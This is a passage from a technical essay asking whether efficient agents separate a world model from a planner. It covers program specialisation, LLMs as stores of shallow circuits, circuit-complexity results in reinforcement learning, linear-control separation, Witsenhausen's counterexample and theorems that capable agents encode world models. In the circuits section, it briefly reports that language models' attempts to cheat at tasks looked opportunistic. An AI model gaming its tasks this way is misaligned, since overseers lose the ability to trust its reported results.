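Millidge offers no measurements or proofs, and the argument bears less on Flint's question than it first seems to, because Flint compares agents that act equally well. An agent that can only reach the charger matches a separated one only until someone sends it elsewhere. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data. An amortised agent can therefore be quite general, but it then needs a larger network and more training. Whether it still uses less computation overall than a separated agent depends on how much its tasks have in common and how many decisions it will make.

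### Merging a planner with its map

*Partial evaluation*, or program specialisation, is a systematic way to make a general program faster when part of its input is fixed. The idea dates from the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics* (2026). A specialiser takes the program and the fixed part of its input, does in advance all the work that depends only on that part, and writes a new program that needs only the rest of the input.

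The following rule sends a robot east if the map shows an open door on that side, and north otherwise:

```
general:      move(map, room) = east if map[room] is open, otherwise north
fixed input:  map = {1: open, 2: closed, 3: open}
specialised:  move(room) = north if room is 2, otherwise east
```

The specialised rule is faster because it has no map to consult. The information that room 2 has no door to the east is stored only in the condition "room is 2", which is also part of the rule for choosing a move. Nobody could replace the robot's information about the rooms without rewriting that rule.

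An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Yoshihiko Futamura found in 1971 that specialising an interpreter to one program has the same effect as compiling that program. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) illustrates the result as a fusion of the program with the interpreter. A planner that reads a map and acts on it is similar to an interpreter, with the map as its program.

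*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) states a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of interpretation for a natural interpreter written in the language it interprets. Programmers have also achieved this in practice. *Specializing Scope Graph Resolution Queries* (2022) notes that the more overhead an interpreter adds, the more partial evaluation can save.

This is the clearest case against the idea that efficient agents keep their parts separate. An agent that stays in one building for years can merge its planner with its map and run faster without changing its behaviour. However, the theorem concerns the overhead of interpretation, not the work of the search itself. According to *Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics*, a specialised interpreter inherits the complexity of the original. A planner that searches will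 still search after specialisation, unless the specialiser also computes the answer for every goal and room, which amounts to building the lookup table.

Specialising takes computation, so it generally saves computation overall only if the program runs many times. *Specializing Scope Graph Resolution Queries* adds that a single run may be enough if it repeats the same code often. A robot that discovers a new door every few minutes would have to specialise again after each discovery, so it would do better to keep its map separate from its planner. A robot that moves to a new building once a year could store its planner and map separately, merge them on arrival and run the merged program until it leaves.

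### Language models as tables of circuits

Large language models may be amortised agents on a huge scale. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, begins by saying that in 2019 its author would have expected systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control. Instead, these models seemed to behave capably without any apparent agent structure.

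The post's explanation is that a language model stores an enormous number of small, shallow circuits and uses the ones that suit the present input. The circuits share neurons, so a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons. One circuit can also take another's output as its input. The post gives an extremely speculative guess that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. Because a network has a fixed number of layers, no circuit can carry out a long chain of dependent steps in a single pass.

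Such a model would have a large store of responses where a separated agent has a planner. It would store small computations instead of the finished answers in Harwood's tables, which makes it far more compact. The post's evidence is how language models behave. On hard problems, they often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to build a better one. Their attempts to cheat at tasks also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

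*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the related but more testable claim that language models can do only the tasks that are close enough to something in their training data. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. One rare task is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A separated agent could change the rules in its world model and keep its planner, whereas an agent with only a store of good chess moves would struggle. But failure at chmess would be only weak evidence that an agent isn't separated, because a separated agent with a poor planner might fail too.

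Many commenters on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* accept the description but dispute what follows from it. Small circuits can combine into something quite different, since even logic gates can form any program if there are enough of them. One commenter thinks human thought works in roughly the same way, with crude mechanisms producing single thoughts and impressive results coming from thoughts in combination. Another points out that a world model could itself consist of many shallow circuits. An outsider could then still recover information about the world from the network, but might not find a distinct representation of the world there.

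The sharpest dispute is about how much a language model can carry over from one step to the next. The author suspects that general-purpose search needs long chains of computation on a world model, and that having to pass on intermediate results one word at a time hinders this. Commenters reply that each new step can also draw on the internal states from earlier positions, which hold far more than the roughly ten bits in a word. The author admits that long written reasoning allows many more steps in sequence, and hasn't worked out how this changes the overall picture. It may change it a great deal, because a model can search in its written reasoning even if no single pass contains a search.

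### What small circuits can represent

Complexity theory has exact results about what a network of limited depth can compute. A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates and inputs, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Since each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n.

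The class AC⁰ contains the functions that such a family can compute with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that as n grows, the depth stays the same and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate may have any number of inputs. The larger class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses circuits to compare a world model with a value function. Its introductory example is a puzzle with a row of n bits. On each move the agent flips any two bits, and it earns a reward whenever all the bits are 0. From 1001 it can reach 0000 in one move by flipping the first and last bits.

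A very shallow circuit can compute the rules of the puzzle. It checks for the reward by testing whether every bit is 0, and it predicts each bit of the next state from that bit's old value and whether the move includes its position. The value function is harder to compute. Each move changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it unchanged, so an agent that starts from 1011, with three 1s, can never reach 0000. The value of a state is positive exactly when its number of 1s is even. A circuit that computes the value function therefore also determines whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and theorists have known since 1984 that no family of circuits in AC⁰ can do that.

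But an agent doesn't need the value function to solve the puzzle. It can flip the first two 1s and repeat until fewer than two remain. If a single 1 is left, the agent can't reach the reward, so every move is equally good. If all the bits are 0, the agent can name the same position twice, which changes nothing. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can find the first two 1s, so the optimal policy is also in AC⁰. If the target is some other pattern, the agent can flip the first two bits that differ from it, so one short rule covers all 2^n targets without search. An agent with many possible goals therefore doesn't always need a planner.

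Zhu and colleagues also study a broader family of problems, in which the state consists of control bits and representation bits. The control bits point to one of the representation bits, and the agent either flips that bit or advances the pointer. It earns a reward when the representation bits match a target and the pointer has reached the end. Here too the transition and reward functions are in AC⁰ and the optimal value function is not. The separation also usually holds when flips are allowed only under a condition chosen at random from those of a certain simple form. But all these results concern the value function, and none shows that the optimal policy is hard to represent.

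Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out another limit. The value function in the broader family is outside AC⁰ but inside TC⁰, and neural networks with a constant number of layers can compute the functions needed. The gap would therefore make little difference to a neural network, so Feng and Zhong looked for a wider one.

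They use two larger classes of yes/no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of NP. The hardest problems in P are *P-complete*, and most theorists believe that even many processors working in parallel can't solve them quickly.

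One of their constructions hides an NP-complete problem in the agent's first decision. The problem is *3-satisfiability*. It starts from a formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and asks whether there is a way to set the variables to true or false that makes every clause true. The agent sees the formula and has two options:

1. It can give up, in which case it later receives a reward of 0.5.
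2. It can play. It then sets the n variables one at a time, and receives a reward of 1 if the result satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.

The world model is simple, because it only has to set one variable per move and check each clause against the finished assignment. Both tasks are in AC⁰. But the agent should play only if the formula has a solution, so choosing the optimal first move requires solving the 3-satisfiability problem. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy and the optimal value function is NP-complete, and extend the result to decision problems built from any other NP-complete problem.

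In their other construction, the policy is as easy to compute as the model. The agent sees a circuit with fixed inputs, evaluates its gates one at a time, and earns a reward if the final output is 1. A good policy is to evaluate any gate whose inputs are already known, which the agent can do without knowing the final output. But the value function depends on that output, and computing the value function is P-complete.

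| Decision problem | World model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping pairs of bits | in AC⁰ | in AC⁰ | not in AC⁰ |
| Satisfying a formula | in AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit | in AC⁰ | in AC⁰ | P-complete |

The same gaps apply to neural networks with a constant number of layers and a width that grows as a power of n. Such networks can represent every entry in the table that lies in AC⁰. They can't represent the P-complete or NP-complete functions if, as is widely believed, TC⁰ differs from P and from NP.

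Both teams also ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with tasks such as making a four-legged robot run. They trained agents, then measured how closely networks of a fixed size could approximate each function. Zhu and colleagues found much larger errors for the value function than for the transition and reward functions in all five environments they tested. Feng and Zhong tested four environments with networks of several sizes, and consistently found the largest errors for the value function, smaller ones for the policy and the smallest for the model. Part of the gap may come from the simulator. A robot's body moves very little between steps, so a network that copied the present state would predict the next one fairly well.

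These results compare what an agent might store, and do not compare separated agents with entangled ones. When the policy is easy, as in the puzzle with pairs of bits, the agent can store it and needs neither a separate model nor a planner. Storing a model saves a lot of space when the policy is hard. With 50 variables and 50 clauses there are 10^300 possible formulas, so a table with one bit for the first move in each formula would need 10^300 bits. A single formula takes about 1,000 bits, and the rules for setting variables and checking clauses are short.

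The planner still has to work out whether the formula has a solution. If it tries every assignment, it may have to check 2^50 of them, about 1.1 quadrillion, before it can conclude that there is none. Practical solvers do far better on most formulas, but nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. An entangled agent faces the same difficulty, because any agent that always makes the right first move has worked out whether the formula has a solution.

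## Linear control, where separating estimation from control is provably optimal

Control theory has a theorem about dividing an agent in two. It concerns agents that see the world only through noisy sensors, and gives conditions under which such an agent loses nothing by first estimating the state of the world and then choosing its action from the estimate. Control theorists call this the *separation principle*. Its best-known form has four conditions:

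- The dynamics are linear, so each next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and random noise.
- The cost is quadratic, so it adds up squared distances from a target and squared actions, each with a weight.
- The noise is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve.
- The agent remembers all its past observations and actions.

The best controller then has two parts. A *Kalman filter* keeps an estimate of the state by predicting the next state, comparing the prediction with the sensor reading and correcting for part of the difference. A multiplier, called a *gain*, then turns the estimate into an action. The designer computes this gain as if the controller could see the state exactly. No other controller, linear or nonlinear, has a lower expected cost.

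The filter is a world model because it contains the dynamics and an estimate of the state. The designer does the planning in advance, so the gain is the only part of the planner left in the agent.

### A robot that has to stay near a mark

Suppose a robot in a long corridor has to stay near a mark on the floor. Its position x is its distance east of the mark, and at each step it chooses a move u and receives a sensor reading y:

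x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + wheel noise

y(t) = x(t) + sensor noise

Each step costs x² + u², so the robot pays both for being away from the mark and for moving. Both kinds of noise have variance 1. At each step the separated controller makes a prediction p, corrects it to get the estimate x̂, and acts:

p(t) = x̂(t−1) + u(t−1)

x̂(t) = p(t) + L (y(t) − p(t))

u(t) = −K x̂(t)

Let q and r be the cost weights on distance and movement, and w and v the variances of the wheel noise and the sensor noise. If the robot runs indefinitely, the gains settle at values that satisfy

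K = P / (r + P), where P = q + rP / (r + P)

L = M / (v + M), where M = w + vM / (v + M)

P is the future cost that each squared metre of distance adds, and M is the variance of the error in the filter's prediction. The equations for K contain only cost weights, and those for L contain only noise variances. When both weights and both variances equal 1, the equations reduce to P² = P + 1 and M² = M + 1, whose positive solution is 1.618. Both gains are therefore 1.618 / 2.618 = 0.618.

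The costs don't affect the filter because this robot can't improve its estimate of its position by moving, however low the cost of movement. The robot knows which move it chose, so the move shifts its position and its estimate by the same amount and leaves the error between them unchanged.

The noise doesn't affect the control gain because of an algebraic identity. With all the weights and variances equal to 1, the average cost per step is

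P + (1 + P) × the average of (u + Kx)²

The robot's choices affect only the squared term. A robot that could see x would make that term zero by choosing u = −Kx, however large the noise. A robot that can't see x does best to use the same formula with x replaced by its average value given all the observations so far, which is what the filter computes. The cost is 2.236 per step, of which 0.618 is due to not seeing the position.

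Both gains depend on the dynamics. If the floor sloped so that the robot's distance from the mark doubled before each move, K would become 1.62 and L 0.81. The control gain therefore contains information about how the world changes, and an engineer who replaced only the filter to account for the slope would leave the robot with the wrong control gain.

### Merging the filter with the gain

The robot can do without the estimate. Its last move was −K times its last estimate, so that estimate was −u(t−1)/K. Substituting this into the three lines of the controller gives

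u(t) = (1 − K)(1 − L) u(t−1) − K L y(t)

u(t) = 0.146 u(t−1) − 0.382 y(t)

If the last move was 1 and the sensor now reads 2, both versions choose −0.618. Both need two multiplications per step, but the separated version also needs three additions or subtractions, while the merged one needs only one subtraction. Merging them is a simple case of partial evaluation, with the two gains as the fixed input.

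The saving can be larger in bigger systems. With ten state variables, one sensor and one motor, a filter and gain written out in full take about 140 multiplications per step. A formula that uses the last ten actions and the last ten readings produces the same actions with 20. An engineer can narrow the gap by choosing state variables that simplify the filter's equations.

The separation principle guarantees that at least one optimal controller separates estimation from control, but others may merge them. For one fixed goal, the merged rule chooses the same actions as the separated controller and uses less computation per decision. By that measure, it is a counterexample to the claim that the most efficient agent must be separated, though a modest one, because neither controller plans while it runs.

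Separation becomes useful when the goal changes. Suppose the penalty on movement doubles to r = 2. The control gain falls to 0.5 and the filter doesn't change, so an engineer has to replace only one number in the separated controller. In the merged rule both coefficients change, to 0.191 and −0.309. A robot with 40 possible movement penalties has to store 41 numbers if its controller is separated (40 control gains and one filter gain) and 80 if it is merged. This is a small example of how separation saves storage when an agent has many goals.

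An outsider can still calculate the estimate from the merged robot's last move, since x̂ = −u/K, or −1.618u with the original costs. The robot therefore meets the weakest of the three senses of separation, although it has no module for the estimate. But the outsider has to know K, which can't be worked out from the merged rule alone. For example, a robot with r = 1 and a sensor variance of 2 has gains K = 0.618 and L = 0.5, the reverse of those of the robot with expensive movement, and its merged coefficients are also 0.191 and −0.309. The two robots have different goals and sensors but follow the same rule. After a move of 1, the estimate is −1.618 for this robot and −2 for the one with expensive movement.

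Reading the state off a single move also works only because there is one state variable. If the robot had to estimate its speed as well as its position, one number from one motor would not be enough to determine both.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The separation principle can fail if the agent forgets what it has observed. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem that has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but splits the work between two controllers that can't communicate directly.

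The state starts at a random value x₀, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An early controller sees x₀ exactly and adds a move u₁, for which it pays k²u₁². A late controller then gets a reading of the new state, x₁ = x₀ + u₁, with noise of variance 1. It subtracts a move u₂ free of charge, and the final cost is the square of whatever remains:

total cost = k² E[u₁²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²]

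The late controller knows neither x₀ nor u₁. Dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from the last decision, therefore can't solve the problem (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*).

Suppose a designer separates estimation from control and computes the early controller's rule as if both controllers could see the state. The early controller should then do nothing, because the late one could cancel x₁ at no cost. But the late controller has only a noisy reading. On the usual benchmark, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, this design costs 25/26, or about 0.962. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives the cost of the best linear strategy as 0.96, which is hardly better. One way to achieve that cost is for the early controller to move the state about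 4% of the way towards zero.

Witsenhausen's own strategy moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The late controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes it mistake one for the other. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) writes the general rule as u₁ = a · sign(x₀) − x₀, and notes that this rule beats the best linear strategy when k² is small.

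But two levels are too few, because the early controller has to make many large moves. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) improved the early and late rules in turn, without assuming a shape for either. The early rule became a staircase with several slightly sloping steps, so the early controller moves each state only to a nearby level.

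| Strategy on the benchmark | Cost of early moves | Cost of late errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early move | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels | 0.40423 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Staircase found by Kron and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The staircase has a cost of 0.16692462, the lowest known in 2012. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, credits another algorithm with the best-known results, but the best costs that Telsang and colleagues list also round to 0.167. The separated recipe's cost is nearly six times as high. Kron and colleagues attribute the difference to signalling, in which the early controller's move changes the state and also carries information to the late controller.

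Nobody knows how much better a strategy could be. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) compares the figure of 0.167 with a proven lower bound 12.5 times smaller, but describes that bound as quite loose.

Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear strategies are optimal. By their formula, linear strategies are always optimal if σ is at most 1/2, but for σ = 5 they are optimal only if k is at least about 1.98, so early moves have to be heavily penalized. When k is below the threshold, they argue, the best early rule isn't "tame", so it can't be made of finitely many polynomial pieces, as a finite staircase is.

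This proof is new and unreviewed, and it conflicts with Telsang and colleagues, who describe linear strategies as optimal for σ = 5 and k = 1. Numerical searches can't easily settle the disagreement because, as Lu and Li point out, they may miss gains confined to rare starting states. Lu and Li's own searches found a strategy better than the best linear one at only 39 of the 106 points they tested below their boundary.

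Finding a good joint strategy can also take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) studies a version where the state and the noise are whole numbers and the n possible starting states are equally likely. For any ε above 0, finding a strategy whose objective value is at most n^(2−ε) times the minimum is NP-hard. With 100 starting states, that factor can be close to 10,000. So a designer with limited computation may have to accept a separated design even where a better joint one exists.

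The two controllers could be one agent at two different times, if it forgets in between what it saw. An agent that remembered x₀ could make no early move, cancel x₀ afterwards and incur no penalty. But an efficient agent might also try to use less memory. A robot with very little memory may do better to stop only at a few easily recognised places, so that it can work out later where it is.

### When an action is also an experiment

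Even an agent that remembers everything can perform worse by separating estimation from control if its actions affect how much it learns. Engineers call this *dual control* because each action both changes the world and gathers information.

Suppose the corridor robot is 10 metres from its mark, and there is an even chance that its motor is wired backwards, so that a command of u moves it by −u instead of u. There is no noise. The robot gets two commands, and after each one it receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the mark. The commands themselves carry no penalty.

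A controller that first estimates the motor's effect gets an average of zero, so it stays where it is, incurs a cost of 100 twice and learns nothing about the motor. Even a controller that considered both possibilities would stay put if it looked only one command ahead, because a command of u raises the expected cost of that step from 100 to 100 + u².

A better controller first tries a command of 1. This leaves the robot 9 or 11 metres from the mark, with an average penalty of 101, and reveals the motor's direction. The controller can then drive the robot straight to the mark, so the expected total penalty is 101 instead of 200. The separation principle doesn't cover this robot because the motor's unknown direction multiplies the command, so the dynamics are not linear in the unknowns.

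### Planning with beliefs

The agent can again use a separate model and planner if the model gives the planner a *belief state* instead of a single estimate. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. For the robot that doesn't know which way its motor is wired, the belief state consists of its known position and a 50% chance that the wiring is backwards.

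Once an agent has its exact belief state, the rest of its history adds nothing to its predictions, so a planner given only the belief state can do as well as one given the whole history. This holds for partly observed problems in general, if the agent knows the probabilities that govern its world. In the linear case, the belief is a bell curve whose width doesn't depend on the agent's moves, so the planner needs only its centre.

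A planner for belief states also has to work out how future observations would change the belief. The test command is worth giving only because its result will change the 50% to 0% or 100%. The planner must therefore query the world model about imagined commands and readings. The planner and the world model can still be separate modules, but much more information has to pass between them.

Exact beliefs can be enormous. If all 180 possible doors in the robot's building are unknown, the robot has 2^180 floor plans to consider, about 1.5 × 10^54. One probability per door isn't enough to represent the exact belief once the robot has a log of journey times like the one in the ten-door example.

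Exact plans can be even larger, because a plan has to include a move for every observation that might come next. With four possible moves and 16 possible observations, a three-move plan contains 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 choices, so there are 4^273 such plans, or about 10^164. Practical methods avoid listing them all, but no known method finds an exact plan for every such problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Agents in large worlds have to approximate, and the best approximation of a belief may depend on the goal, as in the nuclear power plant example.

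### The least an agent has to keep track of

A belief state often contains more than the agent needs. A controller only has to tell two histories apart if they require different actions, now or later. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) defines a system as *minimal sufficient* if removing anything from it would make the agent's tasks unsolvable. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) proves in a general setting that minimal internal systems exist, and that they are unique under some further conditions.

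Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues give an exact test in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025). An internal system is any set of internal states with a rule for moving between them when an observation arrives. It can support a given policy if and only if it sorts the possible observation histories into groups that meet two requirements:

1. All the histories in a group call for the same action.
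2. If two histories in the same group continue with the same observation, the longer histories also share a group.

The coarsest grouping that meets both requirements gives the smallest system, and there is only one.

Their example is a robot in four cells arranged in an S shape, with a sensor that shows only whether it has reached the goal, the last cell. Wherever it starts, it reaches the goal by moving right, up and right again, stopping as soon as the sensor responds. The first and third moves are the same, but the smallest system has to distinguish them because the robot must go up after the first but not after the third. Sakcak and colleagues show that the states of this system correspond one to one with the sets of cells where the robot might be, so a robot that only tracks its place in a list of moves is also tracking where it might be.

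By the same test, the merged rule for the corridor robot is already minimal. Any two histories with different estimates require different moves, so the one number the rule stores has to contain the whole estimate. If the filter also tracked something irrelevant to the robot's costs, such as the corridor's temperature, the smallest system would leave it out.

Sakcak and colleagues conclude that engineers should analyse and design a filter and its policy together, which is advice against strict separation. But their theorem concerns what an agent must store to carry out a policy it already has. They distinguish this from what it would need to work one out, and an agent with a planner has to do both. They also measure an agent's size by the number of distinctions it makes, so the smallest agent may not need the least computation.

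An agent with several tasks generally needs a finer system, because it has to preserve every distinction that any of its policies uses. Sakcak and colleagues apply this to a robot that must be able to take the shortest path to any corner of a room with straight walls and no pillars. Its sensor detects only gaps, the directions in which the distance to the wall jumps because a corner hides part of the room. The current reading isn't enough to choose a direction, because the robot can get the same reading in places where the shortest paths start in different directions.

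The robot needs a *gap navigation tree*, a record of the gaps that starts from its present position and changes as gaps appear and disappear. Sakcak and colleagues sketch a proof that the tree lets the robot take the shortest path to every corner, and conclude that it is the smallest system that does so with this sensor. The tree is a world model that can be used for many goals, but it contains no coordinates or distances.

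## Theorems that capable agents encode a model of their world

The gap navigation tree is the least that one robot with one sensor has to keep track of. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, covers capable agents in general. It proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can work out the transition function of its world from the agent's choices alone, to within a known error.

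The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the true state.
- The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal as well as the history so far.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest one.
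- On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The failure rate δ is therefore relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent being studied has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or designed.

### Turning choices into bets

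Suppose the grid robot's wheels slip one time in ten, and an outsider wants to know how likely a move east from the workshop is to succeed. The outsider gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. It moves north, then tries the move east from the workshop 25 times, with at most k successes.
2. It moves south, then makes the same 25 attempts, with more than k successes.

The robot's opening move only commits it to one of the options. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should choose the more likely option. With a success rate of 0.9, the chance of more than 22 successes is 54% and the chance of more than 23 is 27%. A perfect robot moves south when k is 22 and north when k is 23. The outsider raises k from 0 until the robot first moves north, then estimates the probability as (k − 1/2)/25, which gives exactly 0.9 here.

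An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If δ is 0.2, the robot may already move north when k is 22, because moving north succeeds 46% of the time and the better option 54%. The estimate would then be 0.86.

Each attempt counts as two subgoals, one for trying the move in the workshop and one for the result, and the opening move adds another. The goal with 25 attempts therefore has depth 51. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

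|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability p | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third row shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent may know little about rare events.

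To recover the whole transition function, the outsider repeats the procedure for all 40,000 combinations of room, move and next room. Trying 25 values of k for each takes a million questions. Halving the range of k with each question reduces this to about five questions per combination, or 200,000 in all. The robot answers each question with only its opening move, so it never makes the attempts.

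### Goals for the next step only

The theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals all have to be achieved on the next step, even a perfect agent's policy puts no bounds on any single transition probability. If the robot's moves don't affect where it goes next, every policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An outsider who sees only the policy can't rule out this kind of world, so any one probability could have any value from 0 to 1.

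The policy still shows how actions compare. If the robot has to be in the workshop after one step and chooses east over north, then east is at least as likely to get it there, but the two chances might be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01.

### An experiment with known worlds

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Ten agents learned about this world from each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The bets were simpler than those in the proof, and each offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for three of the amounts of experience.

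| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The error hardly falls beyond depth 50, probably because the agents had not learned the world any more accurately than that. An agent with 500 steps of experience had tried each combination of state and action only five times on average. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the extraction still worked because they did well on average.

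But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a stored model without looking inside the agent. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent designed without a model must encode one too.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the whole state of the world. Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about how agents choose and what they see, each in a different way.

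Nayebi requires good performance only on average over the test goals, and allows random choices. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse option with probability w falls short of the best success rate by a fraction 0.75w, so a 15% shortfall means it picks the worse option 20% of the time. An agent with a small average shortfall must therefore pick the better option most of the time when one is clearly more likely to succeed. The bound on the mean error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, down to a floor that depends on the average shortfall.

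Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well on every test goal, but allows it to make random choices. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin for its opening move always has at least half the best chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The bound is also looser, at 0.18 instead of 0.10 for a true probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures.

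Cifuentes then proves the same bound for agents that don't see the true state. It holds even for a robot in a building where every room looks the same. The goals have no time limit, so the robot can wander at random, and it will eventually have tried to go east from the workshop 25 times without ever knowing that it was there. Only the first move requires knowledge, because the robot has to know which option is more likely.

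This depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals refer to what the robot observes and every room looks the same, the robot can be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Nayebi instead uses goals that involve bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Good performance on these goals doesn't reveal the hidden transition function, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. But it does require the agent's memory to distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different bets.

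Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* studies agents in POMDPs, decision problems in which the agent doesn't see the full state, where the world restarts between episodes. These restarts let an outsider recreate a history and question the agent again. Accepting histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs, instead of requiring exact resets, adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

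| Result | What the agent sees | Required performance | What its behaviour reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | the true state | near the best on every test goal | the transition function |
| Cifuentes | observations | more than half the best on every test goal | the transition function, if goals refer to true states |
| Nayebi, full observation | the true state | good on average | the transition function, on average |
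| Nayebi, partial observation | observations | good on average | distinctions that its memory must keep |
| Goyal and Yadav | observations, with resets | optimal on a rich class of goals | how observations follow from actions |

The goals can also be much simpler than those in the original proof. The bet on 25 attempts, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes proves an error bound for bets with only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot with slipping wheels has a 10.9% chance of 21 successes in a row, a 10% chance of failing on a single attempt, and a 9.8% chance of 22 successes in a row. It therefore bets on 21 successes over one failure, and on one failure over 22 successes. These two choices alone show that its probability of success on a single attempt lies between 0.897 and 0.901.

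Even an exact transition function leaves out some facts about causes. Richens and colleagues point out that it may not determine which of two parts of the state affects the other within a single step. Nayebi adds that it generally can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

### How much a single policy reveals

All these agents accept many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much an outsider learns about the world from the best policy for a single goal. Their world has n states and m actions. The agent sees the true state, and its goal is to maximise a reward that varies with the state. A policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are m^n policies. The outsider knows the reward and at first treats every possible transition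 function as equally likely.

In almost every such world exactly one policy is best, because a tie would need an exact coincidence among the probabilities. Each policy is also best in an equal share of the worlds. If the best policy in a world goes east from the workshop, and we swap the effects of east and north in that room, the new best policy goes north from the workshop and is otherwise the same. The swap therefore pairs each world where one policy is best with a world where the other is best, so the two are best equally often.

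Learning which policy is best therefore leaves a fraction 1/m^n of the possible worlds. The policy and the world share

I(world; policy) = log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits

of information. With 10 states and 4 actions this is 20 bits. Such a world has 360 free transition probabilities, because each of the 40 combinations of state and action has ten possible outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 1. The policy thus leaves nearly everything about the world open. The formula is the same whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period or average reward in the long run.

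It even holds for reward over a single step, if the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the result that one-step goals reveal no limits on any single probability. The 20 bits are comparisons between actions, so they rule out most combinations of probabilities without fixing any one of them.

The list of moves is also exactly twenty bits long, with two bits for each of the ten states. So a list of moves with no map or planner contains all the information the theorem requires.

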